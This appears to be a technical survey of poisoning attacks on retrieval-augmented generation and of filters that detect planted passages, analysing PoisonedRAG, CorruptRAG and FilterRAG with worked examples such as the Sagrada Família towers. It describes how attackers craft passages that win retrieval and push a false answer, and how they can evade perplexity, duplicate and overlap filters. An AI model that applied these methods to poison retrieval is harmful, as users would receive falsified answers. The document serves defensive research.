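# Detecting poisoned passages that carry a whole false answer: statistical outliers, abnormal attention and contradiction

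## How a planted passage changes an answer built on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model writes its answer from those passages, so it can use facts newer than its training data, and it tends to invent less when the passages are relevant and true. Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity work this way, and companies use RAG to answer questions from their private files.

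Retrieving documents also gives attackers a way to change the answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) note that someone can edit a Wikipedia page, publish false news or run a website that the system indexes, and that an insider can add a file to a company's own collection. A planted passage is text that an attacker has added to change an answer, and the target answer is the one the attacker wants. Defence researchers often assume that a planted passage containing the whole target answer will stand out to a detector. How far this is true depends on what the passage must do as it moves through the system.

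### From the collection to the answer

Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into passages. In one of their tests Zou and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words, about 21 million in all. A program called an encoder converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar passages lie close together. When a user asks a question, an encoder converts the question too, and the retriever (the search component) scores every passage:

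score(question, passage) = similarity(embedding of the question, embedding of the passage)

The similarity is usually a dot product or the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. In most experiments *k* is five or ten, while the collection is very large. The collection for Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, has 2,681,468 passages. To be retrieved, a planted passage must score higher than all but a few of the passages in the collection.

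The system then combines a short instruction, the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer. Zou and colleagues instructed the model to answer briefly from the passages and to say so if they do not contain the answer. In this basic design, nothing in the prompt shows which passages deserve more trust. Some systems add a reranker, a second program that reorders the retrieved passages and keeps the most relevant ones for the prompt. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that this step can strongly weaken earlier attacks.

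### The two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must place the passage among the top *k*. Under the generation condition, the model must give the target answer when the planted passage is the only context it reads. Zou and colleagues reason that such a passage is then also more likely to produce the target answer when other passages stand beside it. Provided that the model would not have given the target answer anyway, the chance of success is a product:

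P(success) = P(the retriever selects the passage) × P(the model gives the target answer, once the passage is in the retrieved set)

A planted text works best when it both matches the question and argues for the false answer. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, using five planted texts per question. Texts that only repeated the question made up the entire retrieved set but produced the target answer for just 3% of the questions. Texts that only argued for the target answer made up 48% of the retrieved set and produced that answer for 69% of the questions. Texts that did both made up 96% of the set and succeeded for 97% of the questions.

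*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RealtimeQA, a dataset built around current news. The question is how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's unfinished Sagrada Família are now complete. The correct answer in the dataset is 5 (construction may have moved on since), and the attacker wants the model to answer 3. The planted passage is a sentence of ordinary promotional prose about the church, with the false claim that 3 of the 6 towers are complete. The researchers put the sentence in twice, to imitate a strong attacker while keeping the passage about as long as an honest one. Llama 2, the model tested, answered 3.

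The honest passage printed for comparison quotes a man named Rigol, who said that builders had *started* five of the six towers. The planted text gives a model a plainer answer to the question of how many towers were completed.

The example also shows why a planted passage tends to contain words from both the question and the answer. The passage has to be about the completion of the Sagrada Família's central towers to rank high for this question, and it has to attach the number 3 to that subject to change the answer. The simplest way to do both is in one sentence. The attacker need not copy the question, because embeddings compare meaning and a false statement about a subject already shares most of the subject's vocabulary. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles, Zou and colleagues left the question out of their planted texts, which still took 99% of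 the places.

But an honest passage that answers the question well also contains both question words and answer words, with a 5 where the planted passage has a 3. Finding both in a passage therefore doesn't show that it was planted. A detector needs another sign, either too much overlap or repetition, or a difference in how the passage relates to the others.

### How many passages a "single-document" attack plants

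In a single-document injection, a planted passage states the whole target answer by itself. The literature uses the term both when an attacker plants exactly one such passage for a question and when the attacker plants several, each of which could in principle work alone. Many of the studies that test "single-document" attacks use several passages.

PoisonedRAG, the attack from the 2024 paper of that name, plants five passages. A language model writes each one independently to support the target answer, and the attacker adds wording that matches the question. The system in those experiments also retrieved five passages, and planted ones filled 96% of the places. The well-known 97% success rate was therefore measured when the model had almost no genuine text to read. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages among the five retrieved. Success on Natural Questions was 48%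 with one planted passage, 76% with two and 100% with all five.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises the assumption that an attacker can plant enough texts to outnumber the honest ones. It introduces CorruptRAG, which plants one passage per question where the system retrieves five. The attack can work because usually only a few of those five passages support the correct answer. According to Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *ToxicRAG*, the CorruptRAG passage labels the correct answer as outdated and presents the target answer as current. This can make contradiction a less reliable sign of poisoning, because the passage openly contradicts the others but gives an innocent explanation, and real updates contradict older documents in the same way.

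Later attacks also plant one passage per question. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, targets complex questions, while Lu and colleagues place the target answer in an invented history of how experts came to revise the old one. *InceptionRAG*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gave every attack in its comparison two planted passages among ten retrieved, because its own attack needs two. PoisonedRAG therefore had two complete statements of the target answer in that comparison.

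Success rates without any defence vary enormously between these set-ups, even on questions from the same benchmark, Natural Questions:

| Study | Attack | Planted passages | Honest competition | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 5 of 5 retrieved | none | 100% |
| Zou and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 1 of 5 retrieved | 4 passages from the benchmark's collection | 48% |
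| Choudhary and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 1 of 10 retrieved | 9 passages from Google Search | 5–11%, across five models |
| Lu and colleagues | ToxicRAG | 1 per question | 115–127 honest passages in the whole collection, for 100 questions | 86–91%, across four models |

The models differ too, so the table cannot rank the attacks. Competition from honest passages probably explains a good part of the spread. Lu and colleagues indexed little more than one relevant honest passage per question, and they say that their results do not describe retrieval from the full collection. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) also found that attacks weaken when the collection holds more correct passages. According to Choudhary and colleagues' figures, a single PoisonedRAG passage among nine relevant search results usually fails even without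 a filter.

The number of planted passages also changes the detector's task. One planted passage among nine genuine ones can be an outlier, and the other nine can contradict it. But if all five retrieved passages are planted, a program that compares them with each other will find that they agree.

### The claim that such passages leave three traces

The InceptionRAG paper summarises the common view. Zhang and colleagues write that attacks that put the entire target answer into one document and link it explicitly to the question leave detectable traces: "statistical outliers, abnormal attention patterns, or logical conflicts with surrounding contexts". They conclude that defences which inspect and filter individual documents can catch these attacks. This claim sets up a contrast with the attack they propose, which divides the target answer between two passages so that neither contains it.

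As evidence, they cite existing filters. FilterRAG looks for an excessive density of keywords, a statistical outlier in the wording. The Attention-Variance Filter of Choudhary and colleagues looks for passages that receive abnormal attention. An attention weight is the weight a language model gives to one input token (a word or piece of a word) while it produces an output token. ReliabilityRAG looks for factual contradictions across the retrieved passages.

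The claim is stronger than at least one of its supports. Choudhary and colleagues write that attacks built without knowledge of the attention signal *tend* to produce it as a side effect, and they expressly decline to treat attention as a causal measure of a passage's influence. The phrase about inspecting individual documents is also misleading. A per-document filter does keep or drop each passage separately, but the evidence for that decision may come from well outside the passage:

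| What the detector needs | What it can measure | In the tower example |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text (fluent text scores low); repetition | Fluent prose, but the same sentence occurs twice |
| The text and the question | Shared words; closeness of the two embeddings | "Planned central towers" occurs in both |
| The whole retrieved set | Distance of one embedding from the rest; contradictions between passages | 3 towers complete, against five started |
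| The model's internals | Attention weights and other intermediate values | The weight on the token "3" while the model answers "3" |

A detector can find contradictions with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. The tower example is difficult for such a model because the claim that three towers are complete does not strictly contradict the claim that builders have started five. The planted passage could therefore be false without conflicting with that particular neighbour.

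The four kinds of input also become available to a defender at different times. An operator can check the text alone when a document enters the collection, but can compare a passage with the question only once someone asks it, and compare passages with each other only after retrieval. Attention weights exist only once a model has processed the prompt, and the provider of a closed model such as GPT-4o does not publish them. Choudhary and colleagues instead ran the same prompt through Mistral-7B, a small open model, and used its attention weights.

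### How researchers score attacks and filters

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the target answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under attack. An answer of "3" to the tower question counts towards the attack success rate, "5" counts towards robust accuracy, and "I don't know" counts towards neither.

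Attack success rate needs to be read together with clean and robust accuracy. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, Llama 2 without a defence had a clean accuracy of 61.0% on RealtimeQA. With one PoisonedRAG passage among the ten retrieved, it gave the target answer to 17.2% of the questions, but its robust accuracy was 57.4%. Most of the target answers seem to have replaced answers that were already wrong. A filter can also achieve a very low attack success rate by discarding so many passages that the model can hardly answer anything, which only the two accuracies would show.

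Studies score answers differently. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the output. In one case, GPT-4 answered that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did, and the automatic count recorded this as a success. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the automatic count gave a success rate of 97%, while human readers found 92%. Choudhary and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it contains the right answer and not the target answer.

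For InceptionRAG and its rivals, Zhang and colleagues report the bypass rate, which is the share of successful attacks that still succeed once the filter is in place. A detector produces a false positive when it flags an honest passage or a retrieved set that nobody has attacked. How much harm this does depends on where the detector runs. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest passages and an operator runs it on the whole Natural Questions collection, it will flag about 26,800 of them, compared with five planted passages for each question under attack. If the operator runs it on only the ten passages retrieved for each question, it will flag an honest one for roughly one question in ten, and the answer often won't change because other honest passages remain.

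All these scores depend on what the attacker knew. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to avoid it. Choudhary and colleagues observe that the designers of existing attacks mostly made no attempt at stealth, so a filter's success against PoisonedRAG is evidence of how well it works against an attacker who is not trying to hide from it.

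## The formal argument that a successful minority passage must be detectable

Most of the evidence about filters comes from tests on known attacks, which leaves open what a more careful attacker could do. Choudhary and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, give a general reason to expect a trace. It applies when the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages:

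1. Most of the retrieved passages are honest, and they agree on the right answer.
2. The attacker adds one passage, and the model switches to the target answer.
3. That passage therefore influenced the answer more than the others did.
4. Something in the model's computation must then separate it from the others, and a detector can look for that difference.

Suppose nine passages say that five towers of the Sagrada Família are complete, and a tenth says three. If the model counted each passage as one equal vote, it would answer five. An answer of three means that the tenth passage counted for more than the other nine together. An operator could confirm this by deleting passages one at a time, since the answer returns to five without the tenth passage but presumably stays at three when any other is deleted.

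Step 3 is hard to dispute if the first two steps hold, but step 4 is weaker. Any two passages produce different numbers inside a model, so a detector needs a difference that planted passages share and honest passages mostly lack. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Choudhary and colleagues wrote that planted passages which control the answer "must differentiate themselves from benign ones". In the conference version, they write that such passages must bias the model's inference more than the honest ones do. This states step 3 more exactly, but the move from influence to detection still needs support.

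### A version that mathematicians have proved

For averages, the move is sound. Suppose a fraction ε of the data points is planted, the honest points have mean *H* and the planted points have mean *P*. Then:

shift in the overall average = ε × (*P* − *H*)

An attacker who controls a tenth of the points and wants to move the average by one unit has to put those points ten units away, on average. This also spreads the data out, because the gap between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)(*P* − *H*)² to the variance, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. If the honest points had a variance of 1, the total rises to at least 9.9. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, a 2017 paper on robust statistics, uses this effect in a filter that finds a direction in which the data vary too much and uses it to locate the points responsible. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016)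 gives nearly the same intuition as the argument about passages. Bad data that resemble the good data can bias the result only a little, and data that would bias it more end up looking different.

The proof works because a point's influence on an average depends directly on its distance from the other points, so measuring the distance also measures the influence. Nobody has such a formula for language models. A passage can change an answer because it is clearer than its neighbours or claims to be more recent, without differing much from them on any measure a defender knows to check. Choudhary and colleagues define detectability exactly and then measure it, but they do not prove a theorem that ties it to an attack's success.

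### The distinguishability game

Cryptographers often define secrecy through a game. An encryption scheme counts as secure if no efficient program can tell which of two messages an encrypted text contains. Choudhary and colleagues define the stealth of an attack through a similar game between an arbiter, an adversary and a defender.

1. The arbiter draws a question and a target answer, and retrieves *k* passages from the clean collection.
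2. The adversary, who knows the whole system and everything in the collection, writes the planted passages. The corruption budget ε limits them to a fraction of the retrieved set, so with ε = 0.1 and *k* = 10 the adversary gets one. The adversary may add passages but may not edit or delete any. The arbiter then retrieves again from the enlarged collection.
3. The arbiter tosses a coin to decide the order and gives the defender the question and both retrieved sets. The defender cannot see the collection.
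4. The defender guesses which set is the corrupted one.

Pure guessing wins half the rounds, so the defender's score is the distance from one half:

advantage = |P(the defender guesses correctly) − 1/2|

The advantage runs from 0 to 0.5. An attack is τ-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage greater than τ, and a perfectly stealthy attack has τ = 0. The paper's attention-based defender won 78% of rounds on average, which is an advantage of |0.78 − 0.5| = 0.28. One defender with that advantage is enough to show that an attack is not τ-stealthy for any τ below 0.28. Experiments cannot prove that an attack is stealthy, because even if ten defenders do no better than chance, an eleventh might succeed.

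The 78% covers only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended system. This suits the argument, which concerns successful attacks, but the figure is a poor guide to how often a defender would spot planted text in general. If an attack worked on a fifth of the questions and the defender could only guess on the rest, the defender would win 0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 55.6% of all rounds, an advantage of about 0.06.

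The game is also easier than an operator's real task, because the defender sees a clean set and a corrupted set side by side. Suppose a detector gives question A a suspicion score of 10 for its clean set and 20 for its corrupted set, and question B scores of 25 and 40. Comparing the two scores for each question correctly identifies the corrupted set both times. But an operator sees only one set per question and must judge it against a threshold. No single threshold works for both questions, because B's clean set scores higher than A's corrupted set. The attention filter also sees only one set per question, and on average it removed something from 24% of clean sets.

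The defender can also compare the two sets, which normally share nine passages when one passage is planted and *k* = 10. The planted passage must then be one of the two that differ, the other being the honest passage it pushed out. A defender could even win by knowing the right answer, without considering influence at all. A good win rate therefore shows that the corrupted sets differ from the clean ones in some way the defender can exploit, but not that influence must always reveal an attack.

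### What the argument assumes

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions and trace the limitations of their filter to violations of them.

They assume that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted. If more are, the planted passages share the model's attention, no single one stands out, and the filter can miss them all. The filter weakens even below that limit. With four planted PoisonedRAG passages among ten, about a third of the attacks still succeeded. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) do prove a theorem in *ReliabilityRAG*, for a filter based on contradictions, but they also assume that the attacker controls only a small part of the retrieved set, and they consider an accurate defence impossible otherwise.

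The next assumption is redundancy, meaning that at least two honest passages support the right answer. If only one does, the model has to rely on it heavily, and a filter that removes heavily used passages may remove it. *RAGuard* (2026), a proposal for a layered defence, makes the weaker assumption that a correct document exists somewhere in the collection, even if the retriever doesn't always find it. That isn't enough here, because a filter applied after retrieval can't restore a correct passage that the retriever missed.

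The filter also requires the defender to be able to read attention weights, although the planted passage would have just as much influence in a model whose attention nobody could inspect. Choudhary and colleagues write that the ideal measure would be the probability of the answer given that a particular passage is in the set, and they use attention as a substitute. When they read Mistral-7B's attention in place of GPT-4o's, they also assume that the same passage sways both models.

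Finally, the attack has to target the content of the answer. The filter works because words in the planted passage match words in the target answer, and the model attends to them as it writes. A single-document injection fits this assumption by definition. But a planted passage that changes the style of the answers or draws out private data need not contain the words the model produces, and Choudhary and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

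### Influence and falsehood

Much of the argument's force comes from the redundancy condition, because influence shows only that a passage was decisive, and an honest passage can be decisive too. Suppose that nine of ten articles about the Sagrada Família date from years when fewer towers were complete, and that the tenth was published this week. A good system should let the tenth article override the rest. Step 3 then applies to it as it would to a planted passage, and a filter that acts on influence would delete the new article and restore the outdated answer.

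Influence is therefore more useful to a detector when fewer honest passages are decisive. In an invented example, attackers succeed on ten of 1,000 questions, with one decisive passage each. If another 100 questions depend on a single honest passage, only 9% of the 110 decisive passages are planted. If just five other questions do, the share is 67%. Redundancy helps because when at least two passages support the right answer, deleting either one usually leaves the answer unchanged, so hardly any honest passage is decisive. The argument provides no evidence that real retrieved sets have this redundancy.

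A second problem is that a planted passage may need very little influence. In the voting picture, suppose each honest passage that gives the right answer has a weight of one. If all nine honest passages give that answer, the planted passage needs a weight above nine. If only two do, and the other seven merely describe the architecture, it needs a weight above two. If none of the nine answers the question, it needs no unusual weight, and the model uses it as it would use the one helpful passage in a clean set.

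In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide retrieved passages into those that are honest and useful, honest but not useful, and malicious. They argue that a defence is meaningful only when the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones, because otherwise even a human reader could not answer correctly from the passages alone. This is stricter than requiring an honest majority in the retrieved set. If two of ten passages are planted and only one of the other eight addresses the question, the malicious passages are a small minority of the set but outnumber the useful honest ones two to one.

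The retriever returns a fixed number of passages, so a planted passage can also displace one that has the right answer. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies retrieval separately, because a document that resembles the question can push out legitimate evidence before the language model reads anything. If the displaced passage was one of the few with the right answer, the model's answer may change partly because that passage is missing. Step 3 then overstates the influence of the planted passage.

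A successful attack also doesn't always overturn a right answer. As the small drop in Llama 2's accuracy on RealtimeQA suggested, the target answer often replaces another wrong one. In such cases, the premise that the planted passage overcame a united majority is probably false, even though the attack counts as a success.

### Whether a defender can compute the signal

Even where a signal exists, finding it may take too long. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can recover it in a reasonable time without the key. Choudhary and colleagues restrict their game to defenders whose computing time grows manageably with the size of the input, and they leave open whether an attacker could hide a passage's influence from all of them.

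The influence of one planted passage among ten seems hard to hide. The operator can run the model once on the full set and once without each passage, and these eleven runs show which deletions change the answer. If the attacker plants several passages, deleting one may change nothing because the others still support the target answer, so the operator also has to try deleting groups. There are 385 ways to delete between one and four passages out of ten. Testing them all takes far too much computation to do for every question a search engine receives, but it isn't infeasible in the way that breaking good encryption is. An operator who finds the decisive passage this way still has to determine by some other means whether it is false.

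### Why nobody can settle a one-to-one split from the passages alone

Suppose two retrieved passages answer the tower question, one with 5 and the other with 3. Either five towers are complete and an attacker planted the 3, or three are complete and an attacker planted the 5. An attacker who writes as well as an honest author can produce the same pair of passages in both cases. A detector that has only those passages then receives the same input and must return the same verdict, which is wrong in one of the cases. If the cases are equally likely, the detector is right only half the time. More computing power or access to the model's attention would not help, because the model's computation is also the same in both cases.

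Charikar and colleagues describe the same obstacle in statistics. When half the data are fake and differ from the real data only by a shift, no one can tell from the data which half is real.

This also explains why the assumption of an honest majority matters. If nine passages answer 5 and one answers 3, then 5 could be the false answer only if all nine were planted, which the assumption rules out. At five against five, swapping the honest and planted passages leaves the counts unchanged, so the counts can't show which answer is false. With six planted passages against four honest ones, a defender who trusts the majority accepts the attacker's answer. The impossibility does depend on a flawless attacker, and a real one may be detected through clumsy wording or repetition, but these are signs of careless writing, which the attacker can correct.

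Statisticians can get around the symmetry by returning a short list of answers, with a guarantee that at least one is nearly right, or by using a small amount of verified data. Charikar and colleagues connect the two methods by showing that the number of verified data points needed to choose from a list of candidates grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The choice can still be no better than the best candidate. Earlier methods produced only rough candidates, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses that problem. These guarantees concern numerical estimates and do not transfer to language models, but both methods have simple counterparts. A system can report that its sources disagree between 5 and 3, or it can consult something outside the disputed passages.

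Researchers disagree about what can serve as that outside evidence. Shen and colleagues use search rank. When two equally large groups of passages are each internally consistent, their method prefers the group with the higher-ranked passages, on the grounds that search engines have been getting better at resisting manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues reject both rank and timestamps as evidence because attackers can manipulate them.

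Rank seems useful where it reflects a site's reputation, as in web search. In a company's private collection, the retriever may rank passages only by their similarity to the question. Attackers write planted passages to be similar to it, so the higher-ranked of two conflicting passages could easily be the false one. The model's own memory might also help decide between them, but Xiang and colleagues set it aside too, since nobody would need retrieval if that memory were reliable. It may well be out of date on, for example, the number of finished towers on a building site.

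## Measurements of wording: fluency, word overlap and masked-word tests

The filters that need the least computation examine how a passage is worded. They don't compare passages with each other, so they can work even when every retrieved passage is planted. They work only if the attacker has to write differently from an honest author.

### Perplexity and duplicate filtering

A language model can give each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

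perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of the token probabilities)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested whether high perplexity exposes PoisonedRAG passages. They measured the perplexity of every clean and every planted text in the collection and compared detection results at different thresholds. On Natural Questions, the thresholds that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

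The false statements are usually fluent because GPT-4 wrote them. A language model writes by choosing probable tokens, so another language model will usually assign them a high probability too. In the version of the attack for an unknown retriever, the rest of the passage is the user's question, which is ordinary English. Falsehood itself hardly affects the score, since "3 of the six towers" is about as fluent as "5 of the six towers".

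The paper names cl100k_base as its perplexity model, but cl100k_base only splits text into tokens and cannot produce probabilities, so it is unclear which language model produced the result. However, Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found much the same with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of perplexity for honest retrieved passages, and the test missed every passage that Zou and colleagues had written for Natural Questions.

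A randomly chosen planted passage had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen honest one about 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.77), where chance would give 50%. The planted passages were a little less fluent than typical honest text, but a threshold that flagged only the 1% of honest text with the highest perplexity missed all of them. The same kind of threshold missed only 6% of the planted medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated themselves from a template. The same filter can therefore catch nearly all planted passages or none, depending on who wrote them. Researchers have also measured a separate signal, the perplexity of the model's answer.

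Duplicate filtering is meant to stop an attacker who plants the same text several times. Zou and colleagues computed a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint, for every text in the collection and removed texts with matching hashes. The attack's success rate did not change on any of the three benchmarks, staying at 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions.

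Changing a single character produces a different hash, so this filter catches only exact copies. The planted texts all differed because GPT-4 ran with a setting that varies its wording. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also reports low answer accuracy under PoisonedRAG with duplicate filtering. The filter would also miss the tower passage from RealtimeQA, which repeats text within itself, unless the collection contained a second copy of the whole passage.

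### How FilterRAG counts matching words

A planted passage can be fluent and still contain unusually many words from the question and the target answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) built a filter called FilterRAG on this idea in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They argue that genuine passages usually cover a subject more broadly.

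The defender doesn't know the target answer, so FilterRAG uses a smaller language model to find out what each passage would make a model say:

1. The system retrieves more passages than it needs.
2. The smaller model answers the question from each passage alone.
3. The filter joins the question and this answer, and finds the words in the passage that match a word in either. Words with similar meanings count as a match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.6.
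4. It counts how often the matching words occur and divides by the number of different words in the passage.
5. It drops every passage with a score of 0.2 or more, and the main model answers from the highest-ranked passages that remain.

Edemacu and colleagues call the score Freq-Density:

Freq-Density = total occurrences of matching words in the passage / number of different words in the passage

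Take the question "How many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família are complete?" and this invented passage:

> Visitors to Barcelona can now admire the Sagrada Família, where 3 of the six planned central towers are complete.

The smaller model answers "3". To keep the arithmetic simple, this example counts only exact matches and leaves "of", "the" and "are" out of the matches. The matching words are "Sagrada", "Família", "3", "six", "planned", "central", "towers" and "complete", each of which occurs once. The passage has 18 different words, so its score is 8/18 = 0.44, and FilterRAG drops it. The published formula also counts words such as "the", which would raise the score to 12/18 = 0.67.

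If the same sentence appears twice, every matching word is counted twice, but the passage still has only 18 different words, so the score doubles to 16/18 = 0.89. Ten copies would score 4.44. Repetition raises the score without limit, so the measure is not a proportion, despite its name.

Copying the question into the passage also raises the score. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question in front of every planted text. In the example, this adds seven matches but only two new words, "how" and "many", and gives a score of 15/20 = 0.75. Kumar and Sahaym could not tell from the published material whether the texts used to test FilterRAG included the copied question.

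They did measure how much the copied question matters for another filter, which compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and measures the passage's similarity to the question. When they deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages, 93% of the passages were still retrieved for their questions, but the share that the filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

### The trained version and the results

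A threshold on a single number is hard to set, so Edemacu and colleagues also built ML-FilterRAG, which trains a classifier on several features of each passage. The features are Freq-Density, the raw count of matching words, the perplexity, and the probability that the smaller model gives to its own answer. The classifier combines many decision trees, using XGBoost for Natural Questions and random forest for HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

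For training, the researchers had GPT-4o write five more planted texts per question, in the style of PoisonedRAG's original five. They kept texts that produced the target answer and ranked among the top 15. They trained the classifier on five planted texts and an equal number of honest ones, and tested it on the rest. This split seems to run within each question. If so, the classifier had already seen other planted texts for the test questions, which makes the test easier than detecting a new attack on a new question.

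The tests used 100 questions from each benchmark, with five planted texts per question in the collection. But Edemacu and colleagues did not simply take whatever the retriever returned. They arranged each retrieved set to contain two planted and two honest passages, and the main model read two of the passages that the filter kept. Llama 3 served as the smaller model. With GPT-4 as the main model, accuracy and attack success were as follows:

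| Benchmark | No attack, no filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, FilterRAG | Attack, ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 83.3% correct, 2.0% target answer | 11.9%, 87.0% | 81.8%, 3.0% | 81.0%, 3.0% |
| HotpotQA | 90.8% correct, 9.0% target answer | 0.0%, 90.0% | 87.0%, 9.0% | 90.5%, 9.1% |
| MS-MARCO | 85.1% correct, 5.0% target answer | 17.3%, 82.4% | 84.0%, 9.0% | 84.9%, 6.0% |

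Both filters stopped nearly all of these attacks. On HotpotQA, FilterRAG reduced attack success as far as possible, since GPT-4 gave the target answer to 9% of the questions even without any planted text. With FilterRAG, planted texts made up 1% of the final context on Natural Questions, 0% on HotpotQA and 6.5% on MS-MARCO. FilterRAG let through the most planted text on MS-MARCO, although Edemacu and colleagues suggest that the longer passages in that benchmark make planted text easier to recognise.

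The loss of accuracy varied with the main model. The paper's conclusion gives the gap from an unattacked system as "merely up to 0.2%", which matches the result for ML-FilterRAG with GPT-4 on MS-MARCO. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, FilterRAG's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points below that of the unattacked system. With Llama 3 on MS-MARCO, the gap was almost 16 points.

Edemacu and colleagues also tested the version of PoisonedRAG that adapts its text to a known retriever. On MS-MARCO, planted text still made up 12.5% of the final context after filtering with FilterRAG, and 15.5% with ML-FilterRAG. On HotpotQA, FilterRAG again removed all the planted text, but GPT-4's accuracy was only 73.3%, compared with 87.0% under the simpler attack. Edemacu and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is odd because a genuine passage's score doesn't depend on which attack produced the planted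 ones.

The filter's performance also depends on the smaller model. When the researchers replaced Llama 3 with the older Llama 2, the planted share of the context on MS-MARCO rose from 6.5% to 21.5%. They think a more capable model gives clearer answers from each passage, which makes the matching more accurate. All these results come from the team that designed the filters, though Zhang and colleagues later re-tested five filters, including FilterRAG.

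### Honest sentences with the same overlap

True answers share these words too, so FilterRAG cannot distinguish them from false ones. The invented passage would still score 8/18 with 5 in place of 3.

Two texts that Zou and colleagues printed for another purpose show the same problem in real data. The question is who wrote the song "What Child Is This?", and the target answer is John Newton. The first sentence of the honest passage names the song and says William Chatterton Dix wrote its lyrics in 1865. It has 17 different words, of which "child", "William", "Chatterton" and "Dix" match exactly, so it scores 4/17 = 0.24. The planted passage, including the copied question, has 31 different words and seven occurrences of matching words, so it scores 7/31 = 0.23. Both scores are above FilterRAG's threshold, and the honest sentence's is slightly higher. FilterRAG's looser matching would raise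 both.

In the collection, the honest passage continues after that sentence, which probably lowers its score. In the tower example, suppose the same sentence, with the correct number, appears in a 100-word encyclopaedia passage with 70 different words. If the rest of the passage repeats "Sagrada Família" once and "towers" twice, the score is 12/70 = 0.17, and the filter keeps the passage.

Freq-Density measures how little a passage contains besides the answer to the question, so other material around the answer protects an honest passage. Planted texts often contain little else because attackers keep them short. Zou and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4 for about 30 words. But a good definition or a short reference entry also contains little besides the answer. Operators who cut their documents into smaller pieces can therefore expect more honest passages to exceed the threshold.

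Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that their filters misclassify some honest texts, FilterRAG more often than ML-FilterRAG, but they report no false-positive rate. They give the classifier's overall accuracy on test passages, which was 98.2% for HotpotQA, 97.0% for Natural Questions and 85.0% for MS-MARCO. These figures don't separate honest passages that the classifier flagged from planted ones that it missed. The paper also gives no results for retrieved sets without an attack, so it doesn't show what an operator would lose by running the filters in normal use. In a survey of 21 published evaluations of defences, Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 also gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

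The tests of different thresholds provide some indirect evidence. Edemacu and colleagues varied FilterRAG's threshold on MS-MARCO with GPT-4:

| Threshold | Planted share of the final context | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

At a threshold of 0.1, hardly any planted text remained, but accuracy was almost 23 points below the unattacked system's 85.1%. Most of that loss must come from clean passages that the filter removed. The filter also works well only within a narrow range of thresholds, since at 0.3 planted text already made up almost a quarter of the context.

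The default threshold of 0.2 gave the best accuracy in this table. Edemacu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing it, so it may be partly fitted to the test data. An operator who has never seen the attack can't make such a table and would have to set the threshold from unpoisoned passages alone.

The similarity cut-off also involves a trade-off. When only identical words counted as matches, planted texts made up 41.5% of the final context, because synonyms and different forms of a word no longer raised the score. At a loose cut-off of 0.4, FilterRAG removed all the planted text, but accuracy fell to 49.7% because too many genuine passages also seemed to match.

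### GMTP and the words that drive retrieval

Some attackers add words that make little sense to a reader but bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's. Perplexity can miss such words because it averages over the whole text. Suppose a passage has 40 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and 30 strange tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its perplexity is about 287. With only five strange tokens it is about 40, which would not be suspicious.

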